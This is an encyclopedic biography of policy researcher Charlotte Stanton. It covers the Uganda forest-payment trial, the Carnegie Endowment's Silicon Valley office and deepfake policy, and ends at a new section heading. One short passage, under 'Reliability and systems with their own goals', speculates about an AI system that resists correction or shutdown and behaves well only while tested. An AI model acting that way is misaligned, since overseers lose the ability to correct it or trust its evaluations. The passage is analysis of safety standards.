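# Charlotte Stanton and the Carnegie Endowment's Silicon Valley office

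## Education, United Nations work and the Uganda forest trial

Charlotte Stanton is a policy researcher who became the first director of the Silicon Valley office of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank founded in 1910 and based in Washington. At the Endowment, she worked on artificial intelligence and its effects on relations between countries. Much of her earlier work was on forests and climate, and the best documented part of it is an experiment in Uganda that paid people not to cut down their trees.

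Stanton holds a BA from Princeton, an MA from the University of Cape Town and a PhD from Stanford. The only source for these degrees is the Carnegie Endowment's undated biographical page, *Charlotte Stanton*. According to the same page, she worked for the United Nations in Kenya before her doctorate, running projects across four continents, and co-authored five peer-reviewed articles while at Stanford.

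A second source on Stanton's United Nations years is Nigel Varty, an environmental consultant who evaluated the Uganda project for the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which has its headquarters in Nairobi. Varty (2015), in *Terminal Evaluation of the Project*, lists Stanton among his interviewees as a former UNEP Task Manager, the official who supervises a project for the agency. His narrative does not name the project's first Task Manager, but he writes that she held the post in 2008 and 2009, left for a Stanford PhD and later co-wrote the research report, a description that fits only Stanton.

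### How a conservation project became an experiment

The idea began with Uganda's National Environment Management Authority and a local nonprofit, the Chimpanzee Sanctuary and Wildlife Conservation Trust. They wanted to pay forest owners in the western district of Hoima to preserve a corridor of trees between two reserves. Economists use the term "payments for ecosystem services" for schemes that pay landowners on condition that they protect nature. The sponsors sought funding from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects in developing countries.

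According to Varty, the fund's secretariat was then encouraging more research within its projects, and the Task Manager was already promoting randomized trials. She recommended that the Ugandans redesign their scheme as one, and introduced them to the first lead researcher and to Innovations for Poverty Action, a nonprofit that runs such trials.

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign a program by chance so that they can attribute later differences between the groups to it. Without random assignment, an owner who never meant to cut any trees has every reason to sign up for the payments. Comparing owners who joined with owners who did not would therefore credit the payments with saving forest that would have survived anyway.

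According to her Carnegie Endowment biography, Stanton persuaded Ugandan and UN policymakers to back the first randomized controlled trial in the Facility's $3.4 billion portfolio. Varty's history supports the account of her persuading them, but the claim that the trial was the portfolio's first rests on the biography. Varty more cautiously calls the project the Facility's first to test this kind of payment, and "apparently" the first major research-focused project that UNEP managed with the Facility's money.

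The change of purpose created two camps, which Varty says persisted to some extent until his evaluation. The Ugandan authority wanted less deforestation and cared less about the research. No Ugandan researchers helped to design the study or analyze its data. Varty rated the project satisfactory overall but its national ownership "moderately unsatisfactory". He also said people might see a conflict of interest, because Stanton had shaped the project as a UNEP official and later used its data in her doctorate. UNEP's evaluation office found no conflict under its rules. Stanton had started her thesis research two years after leaving UNEP, when the project was well under way, and she used only its baseline data, for one chapter.

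### The trial

*Cash for carbon*, published in *Science* in July 2017, reported the trial's main results. Seema Jayachandran, an economist at Northwestern University, was the lead author. Her co-authors were Joost de Laat, Eric Lambin, Stanton, Robin Audy and Nancy Thomas. According to a Stanford press release, *Paying Farmers Not to Cut Down Trees in Uganda*, Stanton was part of a research team that Lambin led.

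The researchers chose 121 villages in Hoima and neighboring Kibaale and surveyed 1,099 forest owners. Public lotteries then picked 60 of the villages for the program. Owners there could sign a two-year contract paying 70,000 Ugandan shillings, about $28, per hectare per year. They had to enroll all of their primary forest, and monitors made spot checks for fresh cutting. Owners could earn more by planting seedlings. With an average holding of two hectares, a typical participant could earn $56 a year, which was 5% of average household income but 16% of the median.

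The team measured tree cover using images from QuickBird, a commercial satellite, taken before the program and again about a year and a half into it. Each pixel covered a square of ground 2.4 meters wide, smaller than the crown of a typical mature tree, and software classified every pixel as tree or not tree. At that resolution, the researchers could detect owners thinning a forest as well as clearing it. Estimates based on the forest's outer edge miss thinning.

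Tree cover fell by 9.1% in the villages without the program and by 4.2% in those with it. The second figure is the loss in the comparison villages minus the program's effect as estimated by the regression. The program saved about 5.5 hectares of tree cover per village. This estimate is statistically significant but imprecise, since its standard error of 2.65 hectares implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 10.7 hectares.

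An earlier analysis had found a much weaker effect. In 2015 Varty reported a deforestation rate only 1.64 percentage points lower in the program villages, a difference that was not statistically significant, and he urged the researchers to finish their work on the satellite data. A June 2016 working paper, *Cash for Carbon*, put the losses at 2% to 5% with the program and 7% to 10% without it. UNEP's *Fresh look-back at a Payment for Ecosystem Services (PES) project in Uganda* (2016) printed the old and new results together without reconciling them. The later analysis is more complete and deserves more weight, but the earlier result is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the effect.

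Tree loss fell by about half, even though only 32% of eligible owners enrolled. Jayachandran and colleagues suggest that the people who joined would otherwise have cut more than their neighbors, or that some owners outside the scheme also held back. The gap between the two percentages may also be due to chance. The researchers calculated that the program would have saved no forest if the 32% had been the owners least inclined to cut. Most of those who stayed out had not heard of the program or did not know what it was, and some feared a plot to take their land.

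### Did the cutting move elsewhere?

An owner could take the money for one plot and fell trees on another, which researchers call leakage. The main defense against this was a satellite comparison that covered each village's whole area, including land that was not enrolled. If an owner had spared a contracted plot and cleared a neighbor's instead, the loss would have appeared in the same village total and canceled the gain.

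Cutting could also have moved outside the village. If participants had been taking wood illegally from government forest reserves, the program would have looked more effective near them, but the researchers found no such pattern. Timber dealers might also have turned to neighboring villages for supplies, but comparison villages close to program villages did not lose more trees than distant ones, and owners in comparison villages did not report more visits from dealers.

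The trial's design could not detect whether felling shifted elsewhere through the wider charcoal market. Uganda's cities burn charcoal from all over the country, so a smaller supply from Hoima might lead to more felling in other places. In an article for VoxDev, a site on development economics, the researchers add that city households might switch to other fuels, such as kerosene, which also produce emissions. A program of this size probably had little effect on national prices, but a national program could have a larger one.

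Varty worried instead that the program and comparison villages were too close together. Owners without contracts knew about the payments, and many expected to join later. If they spared trees in that hope, the trial would have understated the payments' effect. But Jayachandran and colleagues found no significant link between owners' expectations about the program's future and how much forest they lost.

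### The price of a delay

The claim that benefits were 2.4 times costs starts from an estimate of 0.368 hectares of forest saved per eligible owner. Subtracting 10% for possible undetected leakage and a small amount for newly planted trees leaves 0.326 hectares. Forest in the area holds about 153.5 metric tons of carbon per hectare, and each ton of carbon produces 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so the program delayed about 183.5 tons of carbon dioxide emissions per eligible owner. Payments cost 20 cents per ton and administration 26 cents, for a total of 46 cents.

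To value the benefits, they used the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the worldwide damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency's middle figure for 2012 was $39 per ton. That figure assumes the emissions are prevented forever, but a two-year program may only delay them.

Postponement still has some value. The authors assumed that the damage per ton grows by 1.9% a year, while they discounted future harm at 3% a year. Waiting one year therefore multiplies the present value of the damage by 1.019/1.03, or about 0.989. Call that number r. They also assumed an average of ten years between felling a tree and the release of its carbon. A delay of d years is then worth:

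$39 × r¹⁰ × (1 − rᵈ)

For a three-year delay this gives $1.11 per ton, and $1.11 divided by $0.46 is 2.4.

The three years depend on what owners do once the money stops, and the authors had no data on that. Their base case supposes that owners cut 50% faster than usual for four years, until they have caught up. They also worked out two more extreme cases:

| After payments end, owners... | Average delay | Benefit per ton | Cost per ton | Benefit-cost ratio |
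| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cut 50% faster until they catch up | 3 years | $1.11 | $0.46 | 2.4 |
| catch up immediately | 1 year | $0.37 | $0.46 | 0.8 |
| return to their normal rate | 2 years, never made up | $0.74 | $0.05 | 14.8 |

In the last case, the cost per ton drops because the program also delays all later cutting, so the same spending covers far more carbon. The authors consider this case the relevant one for a permanent program and estimate from it that averting a ton for good would cost $2.60, though they call the extrapolation "very tentative".

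The headline ratio combines measurement with a guess about behavior, and under the worst guess the program loses money. Stanford's press release blurred this by describing the carbon dioxide as "not released". A summary by J-PAL, a research network, titled *Testing the Effectiveness of Payments for Ecosystem Services*, more accurately uses "delaying". The program still compares favorably with other policies. According to the study, US subsidies for hybrid and electric cars cost 4 to 24 times the value of the carbon dioxide they save.

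### After the payments

The second satellite image dates from before the contracts expired, so it cannot show which outcome in the table occurred. The nearest thing to evidence is Varty's fieldwork in June 2015. He found that many owners were still following their forest plans many months after their last payment. Some valued the contracts because the maps of their forest strengthened their claim to the land. This counts only slightly against the immediate catch-up, because his list of interviewees names nine owners from program villages, and illness forced him to cancel his meetings in Kibaale.

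No one had arranged money to continue. The partners had hoped that companies that depend on the forests, or buyers of carbon credits, would take over the payments, but none did. Varty blamed this partly on a belief, at UNEP and elsewhere, that a research project was finished once its question was answered. Owners told him that the payments had not covered their costs, which included crops lost to animals sheltering in the preserved forest.

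The program also made it harder for people who owned no forest to gather firewood. In the comparison villages, 43% of owners let others gather firewood on their land, and the program cut that share by 17 percentage points. Because the gatherers are generally poorer than the owners, Jayachandran and colleagues suggest that future schemes add small cash transfers for gatherers.

Uganda included payments for ecosystem services in its National Environment Act of 2019. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the trial, lists it in *Informing biodiversity conservation strategies in Uganda and beyond* among several projects that informed the discussions. 3ie claims only that the trial contributed to the law.

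### Two Carnegies and a post at Berkeley

When the *Science* paper came out, Stanton was working at the Carnegie Institution for Science, where her address was in Stanford, California. There she examined how effective California's actions on climate were. The Institution, which does scientific research, is separate from her later employer, the Carnegie Endowment, which studies foreign policy. Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, founded both.

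She also held a research appointment at the University of California, Berkeley, where she studied the medium-term policy implications of artificial intelligence. Her Carnegie Endowment biography, which is also the source for this appointment, doesn't include its dates or the titles of any papers from it. In 2019, when she was running the Endowment's Silicon Valley office, she worked on machine learning with Steven Weber, a Berkeley scholar.

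## The Silicon Valley office and what came after it

The Carnegie Endowment was interested in the technology industry well before Stanton worked there. In July 2015 it hired Rexon Ryu, a former chief of staff to US defense secretary Chuck Hagel, to lead an initiative on diplomacy, technology and innovation. In Carnegie's announcement, *Rexon Ryu Joins Carnegie as Senior Adviser* (2015), its president William Burns spoke of the opportunities and challenges that new technologies posed to "global order".

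On May 12, 2016, the Endowment and Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies held a one-day forum at Stanford. The Carnegie Endowment's agenda, *Inaugural Forum on Technology, Innovation, and International Affairs* (2016), was largely conventional foreign policy despite its title. Panels discussed the Middle East and the rise of China and India, and two former secretaries of state, Madeleine Albright and Condoleezza Rice, spoke off the record over lunch. The last two sessions, an hour and three-quarters in all, were about technology. One covered cyber issues, data and the future of the internet. The other, "Disrupting International Affairs", featured Matthew Stepka, a former Google vice president, and David Rothkopf, a visiting scholar at the Endowment. Neither session's title mentions artificial intelligence, and nothing on the agenda concerns a permanent office.

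Other policy bodies were moving to the area at about the same time. The World Economic Forum launched a technology policy center in San Francisco in October 2016 and planned to have 50 to 60 people there by the end of 2017. Its head, Murat Sonmez, said in Fortune's *World Economic Forum Launches San Francisco Tech Policy Center* (2016) that many regulations were older than the internet and policymakers did not know what to do. Denmark appointed a technology ambassador, Casper Klynge, with an office in Palo Alto. He told The Washington Diplomat, in *Denmark's First-Ever Ambassador to Silicon Valley Tackles Promise and Pitfalls of Big Tech*, that his government wanted to treat technology companies much as it would another country. The Endowment may have had similar reasons for opening an office in California, but no public statement of them is on record.

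Stanton joined the Endowment's Technology and International Affairs Program, which was based in Washington and works on the governance and risks of new technologies. In July 2017 the Endowment named Katherine Charlet the program's first director. Charlet had spent a decade at the Defense Department and the White House, most recently as acting deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy. The program already had a cybersecurity group. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program* (2017), Charlet and George Perkovich, a vice president, would add initiatives on artificial intelligence and biotechnology. The Endowment had therefore only recently decided to take up Stanton's subject.

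### An office with few records

The public record does not show when the Silicon Valley office opened or when Stanton became its director. In July 2017 she was still at the Carnegie Institution for Science. By January 28, 2019, the Endowment had published her Q&A *How Should Countries Tackle Deepfakes?* (Stanton, 2019), about realistic AI-made recordings of people appearing to say or do things they did not. In it, she dated a European Union strategy on disinformation and a Belgian party's fake video of Donald Trump to "earlier this year." Both came out in the spring of 2018, so she probably wrote most of the piece before the end of that year. An appointment in 2018 fits these dates, though late 2017 is also possible.

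The Carnegie Endowment's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) barely mentions the office. Its map of the network shows six global centers, in Washington, Beijing, Beirut, Brussels, Moscow and New Delhi, and its list of center directors does not include Stanton. The only reference to the office is in a short profile of Charlet, which mentions that she worked closely with "teams in Silicon Valley" and three other places. The plural suggests that Stanton had colleagues, but the report does not give their names or number.

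The office's absence from the map is weak evidence about its size or importance. In January 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Locations* left out Carnegie California, which the Endowment had opened in Palo Alto in 2023. The Endowment seems to reserve such lists for its international centers and to count a California office as part of its American operation.

Its budget is also unknown. The Endowment spent $36.4 million in the year to June 2018, but its accounts do not divide the total by office. The Endowment received $2 million from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, whose president, Larry Kramer, had spoken at the 2016 forum, but that money went to the Cyber Policy Initiative, the cybersecurity group that predated Charlet's arrival.

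No published mandate for the office is on record either. The closest substitute is the overall aim of the technology program, which was to "bridge the gap between innovation and policy" in nuclear, cyber, artificial intelligence and biotechnology. In the 2018 report, the Endowment cited its presence in regions at the forefront of innovation as one of its qualifications for this task.

Stanton's known work fits that aim. It included private meetings on election deepfakes, which required contacts at the social media companies. In a later Carnegie paper on deepfakes and the financial system, Jon Bateman thanks her along with more than three dozen social media platform representatives, technologists and others. An office near the companies would have made such contacts easier to build.

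### Joining the Partnership on AI

In May 2019 Stanton announced that the Endowment was joining the Partnership on AI, an organization of companies, civil society groups and researchers that works on the responsible use of AI. Her statement, a few paragraphs long, is the clearest account of what she thought a foreign policy institute could contribute.

In *Joining the Partnership on AI*, Stanton (2019) wrote that AI could make medical diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduce the energy that data centers use. She also argued that AI could undermine long-standing social, economic and political institutions if people developed or deployed it hastily. She gave four examples of risks: AI accidents, synthetic media (images, audio or video created with AI), mass unemployment and algorithmic bias. She discussed only accidents and synthetic media further.

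Stanton defined AI safety as research and regulation meant to ensure that AI systems "reliably perform as desired". She was mainly concerned about accidents, particularly as militaries and energy suppliers built AI into critical systems. She thought preventing them would take technical standards and governance mechanisms, which technical experts, civil society and governments had to create together. The Partnership already had the technical experts and civil society groups, and the Endowment would bring experience working with governments.

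The Endowment had some basis for this claim. It had proposed that the G20 declare cyberattacks on financial stability unacceptable, and by its own assessment in its 2018 report, the proposal had guided several members' decisions. Its researchers were also studying how threats to nuclear command systems could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one without anyone intending it. An accident involving military AI could raise a similar problem, because a government might mistake another country's malfunction for an attack.

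On synthetic media, Stanton expected the Partnership to bring together journalists, civil society groups and social media platforms. She worried that a false recording of a political leader could cause unrest, and worried more that people would stop trusting real recordings. She did not give the Endowment a separate role on this issue, although she had given it one on accidents.

### Reliability and systems with their own goals

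Stanton's definition differs from one centered on AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Software controlling a power grid might mishandle an unfamiliar pattern of demand and cut off power to a city. That software is unreliable, and engineers can look for the fault, test a wider range of conditions and write a standard that other suppliers must meet. If the software instead worked very well toward an objective that its developers did not intend, it might resist correction, since an operator who changed it or shut it down would stop it from reaching that objective.

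Taken literally, the definition covers both cases, because nobody desires the second kind of behavior. But Stanton wrote about accidents and technical standards, which fit the first case much better. Ordinary reliability testing depends on a system behaving in use roughly as it did in the test. A system with its own goals could have a reason to behave well only while someone was testing it, and a standard based on test results might then certify a system that would behave badly in use.

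The phrase "as desired" also does not specify whose desires count. A weapon that reliably does what its commander wants is safe by this definition, whatever it does to other people. This is a considerable gap for a foreign policy institute, since governments often want incompatible things. Stanton may have expected the governance mechanisms she called for to address this gap, but she did not discuss it.

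Her emphasis still made sense for the Endowment in 2019, because governments could start work on standards for military and energy systems without first agreeing on whether machines would ever have goals of their own.

There is more evidence of later work on deepfakes than on accidents. In advice to political campaigns that September, the Carnegie Endowment (2019) named itself and the Partnership among the groups leading work on fake recordings. There is no record of a joint project on military or energy accidents. The Endowment's website lists two pieces as Stanton's recent work. They are about AI's effects on the global economy and on geopolitics, and one is a paper on the machine learning value chain.

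### Departure and other posts

Stanton has left the Endowment, but her biography there does not give a date or reason. Neither she nor the office appears in the Carnegie Endowment's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). The technology program also had a new director, Mike Nelson, by February 2020. It is unknown whether the office closed when Stanton left, and no second director of the office is on record.

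The Endowment kept its ties to the technology companies. In the year to June 2020, Facebook gave the Endowment's technology program between $1 million and $2 million for its Partnership for Countering Influence Operations. This project, on organized attempts to manipulate public debate, is separate from the Partnership on AI. Twitter and WhatsApp each gave it at least $100,000.

According to her biography, Stanton also advised the AI for Good Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the use of AI toward the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and taught a summer course at Stanford's School of Engineering. The biography describes both roles as current, but it is undated, so they may have ended years ago. As of July 2026 she was not on the foundation's team page, *We are AI for Good*, but that page has no section for advisers, so her absence does not show that she has left. Neither the Endowment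 nor the foundation names a later post for her.

### Carnegie California

On June 21, 2023, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) announced "its new West Coast office and program", Carnegie California, in Palo Alto. The Endowment's president at the time, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, said it needed to engage with important decision-makers outside Washington. The founding director was Ian Klaus, who had experience in subnational diplomacy, the dealings that cities and states have with foreign governments and with each other. The announcement listed six other experts on his team.

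Carnegie California has a broader purpose than any recorded for Stanton's office. Its subjects include technology governance, relations across the Pacific, and the role of states and cities in climate change, migration and democracy. Stanton's published work at the Endowment was about AI and its international effects, and California mattered to it chiefly because the companies were there. Klaus and his colleagues study California itself, as a large democracy whose laws and opinions affect other places.

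By January 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie California*, the program was running annual statewide surveys of what Californians think about global affairs and AI. It was also working with states on pilot projects in which residents deliberate online about public questions, with some help from AI. Klaus and Mark Baldassare have written about how views on AI in the San Francisco Bay Area differ from those in the rest of the state. Eight of the 14 people listed as program experts were nonresident scholars.

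The program's work on AI regulation is the closest to Stanton's interests. Its research includes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, about the most advanced AI systems. The program also has a collection on AI policy in states and cities, which the Carnegie Endowment introduces with California's Senate Bill 1047. That 2024 bill would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. In her 2019 statement, Stanton wanted governments to help technical experts and civil society create AI standards, but she did not mention US states.

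The Endowment does not present Carnegie California as a successor to the earlier office. The 2023 announcement does not mention Stanton or Silicon Valley. The Endowment's recruitment notice, *Program Assistant, Carnegie California*, calls the program its "newest office" and "newly opened", and does not mention a predecessor.

The one connection is a label on the Endowment's website, which lists Stanton's deepfake Q&A under both the technology program and Carnegie California. The label probably reflects the Q&A's subject, since the piece also belongs to "Tech in Context", a collection that Carnegie California runs. Such labels are also a poor guide to institutional history, since the website lists both the Q&A and Stanton's statement on the Partnership on AI under Iran, which neither mentions.

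## Deepfakes and elections, 2018 to 2019

Stanton's first known publication at the Endowment was her January 2019 Q&A on deepfakes. She explained the technology to readers outside the field and proposed three things governments could do about it. The private meetings on election deepfakes took place around the same time.

### How a deepfake worked in 2019

A deepfake of the kind Stanton described starts with videos of two people, an impersonator and a target. An algorithm learns how each person looks and moves, then generates a new video in which the target talks and moves as the impersonator did. In one common face-swapping design of the time, a neural network learned to reduce any picture of either person to a compact description of expression and pose. Two more networks, one for each person, learned to rebuild that person's face from the description. To make the fake, the user fed in the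 impersonator's footage and had the target's network rebuild the face in each frame. More recordings of the target gave a more realistic result, so politicians, who are often filmed, were easy targets.

Forensic experts looked for bodily details that the algorithms reproduced badly, such as breathing, pulse and blinking. People usually blink more when talking than when silent, and Stanton wrote that the subjects of deepfakes did not. Such a cue may soon stop working once people know about it, because a forger can add footage of the target blinking to the training examples.

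Stanton feared that deepfakes could incite violence, sabotage elections, damage diplomatic relations and be used for blackmail. They might also sink a company's share price by providing false evidence against its leaders. Her main real example, the Belgian party's fake video of Donald Trump criticizing Belgium's stance on climate change, was much milder. It was crude and fairly easy to dismiss, but it drew hundreds of comments from people angry that an American president was interfering in their country.

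She also described the "liar's dividend", a term from the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. As people hear more about deepfakes, they become more suspicious of all video, and a politician filmed behaving badly can more plausibly call the real footage fake, even if nobody has made a deepfake of that politician. Warning the public about deepfakes, as Stanton did, has the awkward effect of adding to that suspicion.

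### The private meetings

Stanton, Kadri and colleagues (2019) give the fullest account of the meetings in *The Legal, Ethical, and Efficacy Dimensions of Managing Synthetic and Manipulated Media*, reporting that the Endowment brought together more than 100 experts from three dozen organizations before the 2020 US election. Bateman (2020), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, counts only "more than three dozen" people besides Stanton, and dates the talks to 2018 and 2019. The two counts may cover different meetings, or people and organizations may have been confused in one of them. Neither source lists the participants or gives exact dates. Bateman's link to the Endowment's "Deepfakes project" points to the Silicon Valley office's part of the website, so that office probably ran the project.

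Bateman calls the talks a starting point for his own work on finance. He concluded that deepfakes could harm individual people and companies but did not seriously threaten the stability of healthy, mature economies. This supports Stanton's worry about share prices, at least for individual companies.

The Endowment said the meetings produced playbooks for responding to fakes and definitions of "inappropriate" election media that "have informed platform content moderation policies". It did not name the policies, and no public copy of the playbooks is known.

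The timing is consistent with the Endowment's claim of influence. *Big Tech's timid deepfake defense* (Axios, June 2019) reported that Facebook had begun considering rules on manipulated media the month before. Facebook announced a rule in January 2020, and Twitter followed in February. The Endowment's page is dated November 2019 but cites a message from January 2020, so someone updated it later, and its claim may refer to Facebook's rule. But Bickert, in *Testimony of Monika Bickert* (2020), told Congress that Facebook had consulted more than 50 experts and did not name the Endowment. Roth and Achuthan, who announced Twitter's rule, did not name the experts they consulted either. The claim that the Endowment influenced these rules therefore comes only from the Endowment itself.

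The companies may have used the definitions, but they did not settle on a common one. Facebook banned only videos that used AI to make a person appear to say words they never said, in a way that would mislead an average viewer. It exempted parody and ordinary splicing. Twitter's rule covered any media that was substantially edited, with or without AI, and shared deceptively. It allowed removal where serious harm was likely.

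The Endowment also commissioned four short papers to brief the participants. In the paper on effectiveness, Megan Metzger of Stanford reported Facebook's claim that showing a post to fewer people, or "downranking" it, cut its spread by about 80%. She also described experiments by Jigsaw, a Google unit. About 70% of people recognized a synthetic video as fabricated when they had to click through a warning page first, compared with about 50% when the warning appeared inside the video.

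In two papers, the philosophers David Danks and Jack Parker of Carnegie Mellon University questioned the ethics of downranking, one of the platforms' most effective tools. They argued that platforms may remove a fake that is likely to do its target significant harm, but that by default they should not downrank one. If the harm was too small to justify removing a video or restricting how people share it, they reasoned, it would rarely justify hiding the video.

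Political campaigns got separate advice. Charlet and Citron (2019), in *Campaigns Must Prepare for Deepfakes*, set out eight steps to take before a fake appeared:

- Promise not to spread fakes of opponents.
- Learn the platforms' rules and how to report a violation.
- Choose a team to handle an incident.
- Get a briefing from experts on current threats.
- Rehearse an attack on the candidate.
- Build contacts at the platforms, fact-checkers and news organizations.
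- Arrange quick access to original recordings.
- Prepare web pages that can carry a rebuttal.

Once a fake is out, the campaign should judge how harmful it is and how fast it is spreading, publish the true version, and then talk directly to the voters the fake has reached. Most of this advice would work just as well against a crude edit as against a deepfake, which mattered in 2020.

### Did deepfakes disrupt the elections?

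Deepfakes had little effect on the 2020 US election, but simpler fakes did circulate. Gold described two edited videos in *Tech's ever-growing deepfake problem*. One, which a White House official shared, made Joe Biden appear to fall asleep during an interview, and the other made House Speaker Nancy Pelosi seem drunk. Charlet and Citron had been right that manipulated footage of a major candidate would appear, but they had also written that real and fake videos might become impossible to tell apart within months.

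There are two main explanations for the scarcity of deepfakes in the 2020 election. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* credits the warnings, which it links to more active platforms, new laws and a better-informed public, and the difficulty of obtaining the technology. Hany Farid, a Berkeley specialist in visual misinformation, gave a simpler explanation in NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (2020). He said that "the slingshot works", comparing ordinary video editing to a slingshot and a deepfake to a bazooka.

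The elections of 2023 and 2024 help distinguish between these explanations because AI tools were much easier to get by then. O'Brien and Swenson (2024) reported in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* that robocalls imitating Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, fake audio of a liberal candidate discussing how to rig the vote spread widely, and many people believed it was real, though it is unknown whether it changed any votes.

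Overall, the evidence favors Farid. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined the 2024 cases in a database kept by the magazine WIRED. Half were not deceptive, and people could have made similar versions of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* objects that there is too little data to call AI harmless. That is a fair objection to the claim that AI had no effect, since a public database will miss fakes shared privately. It is less persuasive as a defense of the worst predictions, because a deepfake that threw a national election into chaos would have been hard to miss.

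Stanton wrote that the technology was ready and that countries had a "shrinking window" to act before a catastrophe, but she did not predict a date. No such catastrophe occurred in either US election. The liar's dividend did appear, as when Trump claimed in August 2024 that a photograph of a real crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated.

### Deciding which uses are unacceptable

Stanton's first proposal was that countries define inappropriate uses of deepfakes, which would help social media companies decide what to take down. She noted that the same technology had good uses, such as re-creating the voices of people with ALS, so a definition had to distinguish between uses of the technology rather than ban it.

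She did not explain who would decide, and her Belgian example shows how hard the decision is. She listed the Trump video as an example of the damage deepfakes could cause. In the legal briefing paper for the Endowment's meetings, Thomas Kadri of Yale Law School listed the same video as valuable political speech, because the party had made it to start a debate about climate change. Danks and Parker would have presumed against such a video in the 2020 US election, since they thought the public's interest in accurate information generally outweighed the value of satire. They suggested that diverse groups assess the intent and content of fakes, which would make the judgments fairer but slower.

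American law limits how the government can enforce a definition. Kadri wrote that an outright ban would violate the First Amendment, which protects many false statements. A politician could still sue for defamation, but would have to prove that the creator knew the video was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The creator may also be anonymous or abroad. Platforms have much more freedom, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects them from liability for what users post and for what the platforms remove. In practice, this left the companies to do most of the defining.

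US states have since tried to regulate election deepfakes anyway. In *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process*, the R Street Institute counted 20 states with laws on AI-generated election misinformation, 15 of them passed in 2024. California, Minnesota and Texas had outright bans, though a federal judge put one of California's laws on hold over free speech concerns. Most state laws only require political actors to disclose their use of AI, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 covers sexual images published without the subject's consent, including deepfakes, but not election deepfakes.

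The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also relies on disclosure. It requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to reveal that the content is artificial, with lighter duties for obvious satire and art. AI providers must mark generated content in a form that software can read.

China acted sooner. In January 2019 Stanton had seen no sign of official concern there, only the state news agency Xinhua experimenting with digitally generated newsreaders. That November, regulators issued rules that required labels on AI-made audio and video and banned their use for fake news. Broader rules on synthetic media took effect in 2023, and more detailed labeling requirements in 2025. China's rules come closest to a national definition of misuse, but they also show the danger of having one, because a government that decides what counts as fake news can suppress accurate reports it dislikes.

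Governments adopted the first proposal in some form, though many required labels instead of listing forbidden uses. No record connects any of these laws to Stanton's article.

### Sharing warnings between companies

Her second proposal was a law modeled on the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That act lets companies share technical signs of an attack with each other and the government, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. They must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Under a similar law for deepfakes, a platform that found a malicious video could alert other platforms before it spread to them, and alert news agencies before they reported it as real.

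The comparison is weaker than it looks because a server that sends out malicious software is dangerous to every company that connects to it, while a fake video can be satire on one page and a deception on another. If companies removed everything on a shared list, one platform's mistake could take a legitimate video off all of them within minutes. An alert might also expose a dissident or a satirist by revealing who posted the video.

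A law could meet some of these objections by limiting alerts to a digital fingerprint of the file and the reasons for thinking it fake, leaving out the user's identity, and letting each company make its own decision. Stanton did not go into this much detail. Section 230 already protected platforms that removed content, so such a law would probably have helped most with privacy and competition rules, which can make companies wary of sharing data.

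No US act of this kind is on record. The nearest equivalent is a voluntary agreement, the AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), which technology companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok signed in February 2024. The signatories agreed to share best practices and to explore "pathways to share" tools and technical signals about deceptive election content, which would be something like Stanton's alert system. They did not promise to remove deepfakes, and their commitments ran only through 2024.

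It is hard to know what the signatories did. For *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center asked all 27 eventual signatories for information, and 12 responded. Across three opportunities to report, companies addressed an average of about two-thirds of their commitments, and outsiders could not check their claims. In reporting on cooperation across the industry, Stability AI, which makes image generators, cited its membership in another organization but no concrete contribution. In 2026 Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology was still urging platforms to renew the 2024 commitments, The American Prospect reported.

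Others were asking for similar cooperation at the time. In the June 2019 Axios article, Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS said platforms should coordinate to stop manipulated videos quickly. The accord's drafters could have taken the idea from many people, or thought of it themselves.

### Paying for detection

Stanton thought governments should at least fund forensic research. She described an arms race between the programs that make deepfakes and those that detect them, and wanted the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to maintain or increase its spending. DARPA later started another forensics program, and in December 2020 Congress passed a law directing the National Science Foundation to support research on detecting AI-generated media. This is the proposal the United States followed most closely, though DARPA was already funding such work when she wrote.

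The usual objection to detection research is that it also helps forgers, who can test their fakes against a published detector and keep the ones that pass. Keeping the detector secret prevents this, but then journalists and small platforms can't use it. Early results were also modest. According to Gold, results reported in June 2020 from Facebook's public Deepfake Detection Challenge, run with the Partnership on AI and others, showed that detection worked only 65% of the time.

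Deepfakes have since become easier to produce and harder to tell from real recordings, according to *Pyrite or Panic?* (Wilde 2025), another Carnegie paper. As of 2026, a speaker's normal blinking is not good evidence that a video is real. Wilde recommends strengthening institutions instead of relying on digital defenses.

Partly for this reason, companies have also turned to proving that real recordings are real. A camera or editing program can attach a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The 2024 accord lists this method alongside watermarks but says that no combination of these tools can fully solve the problem. Better detection of fakes addresses the liar's dividend only indirectly. Signed records offer some defense against it, but they don't help verify the many genuine recordings that have no signature.

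## Machine learning and the balance between countries, 2019

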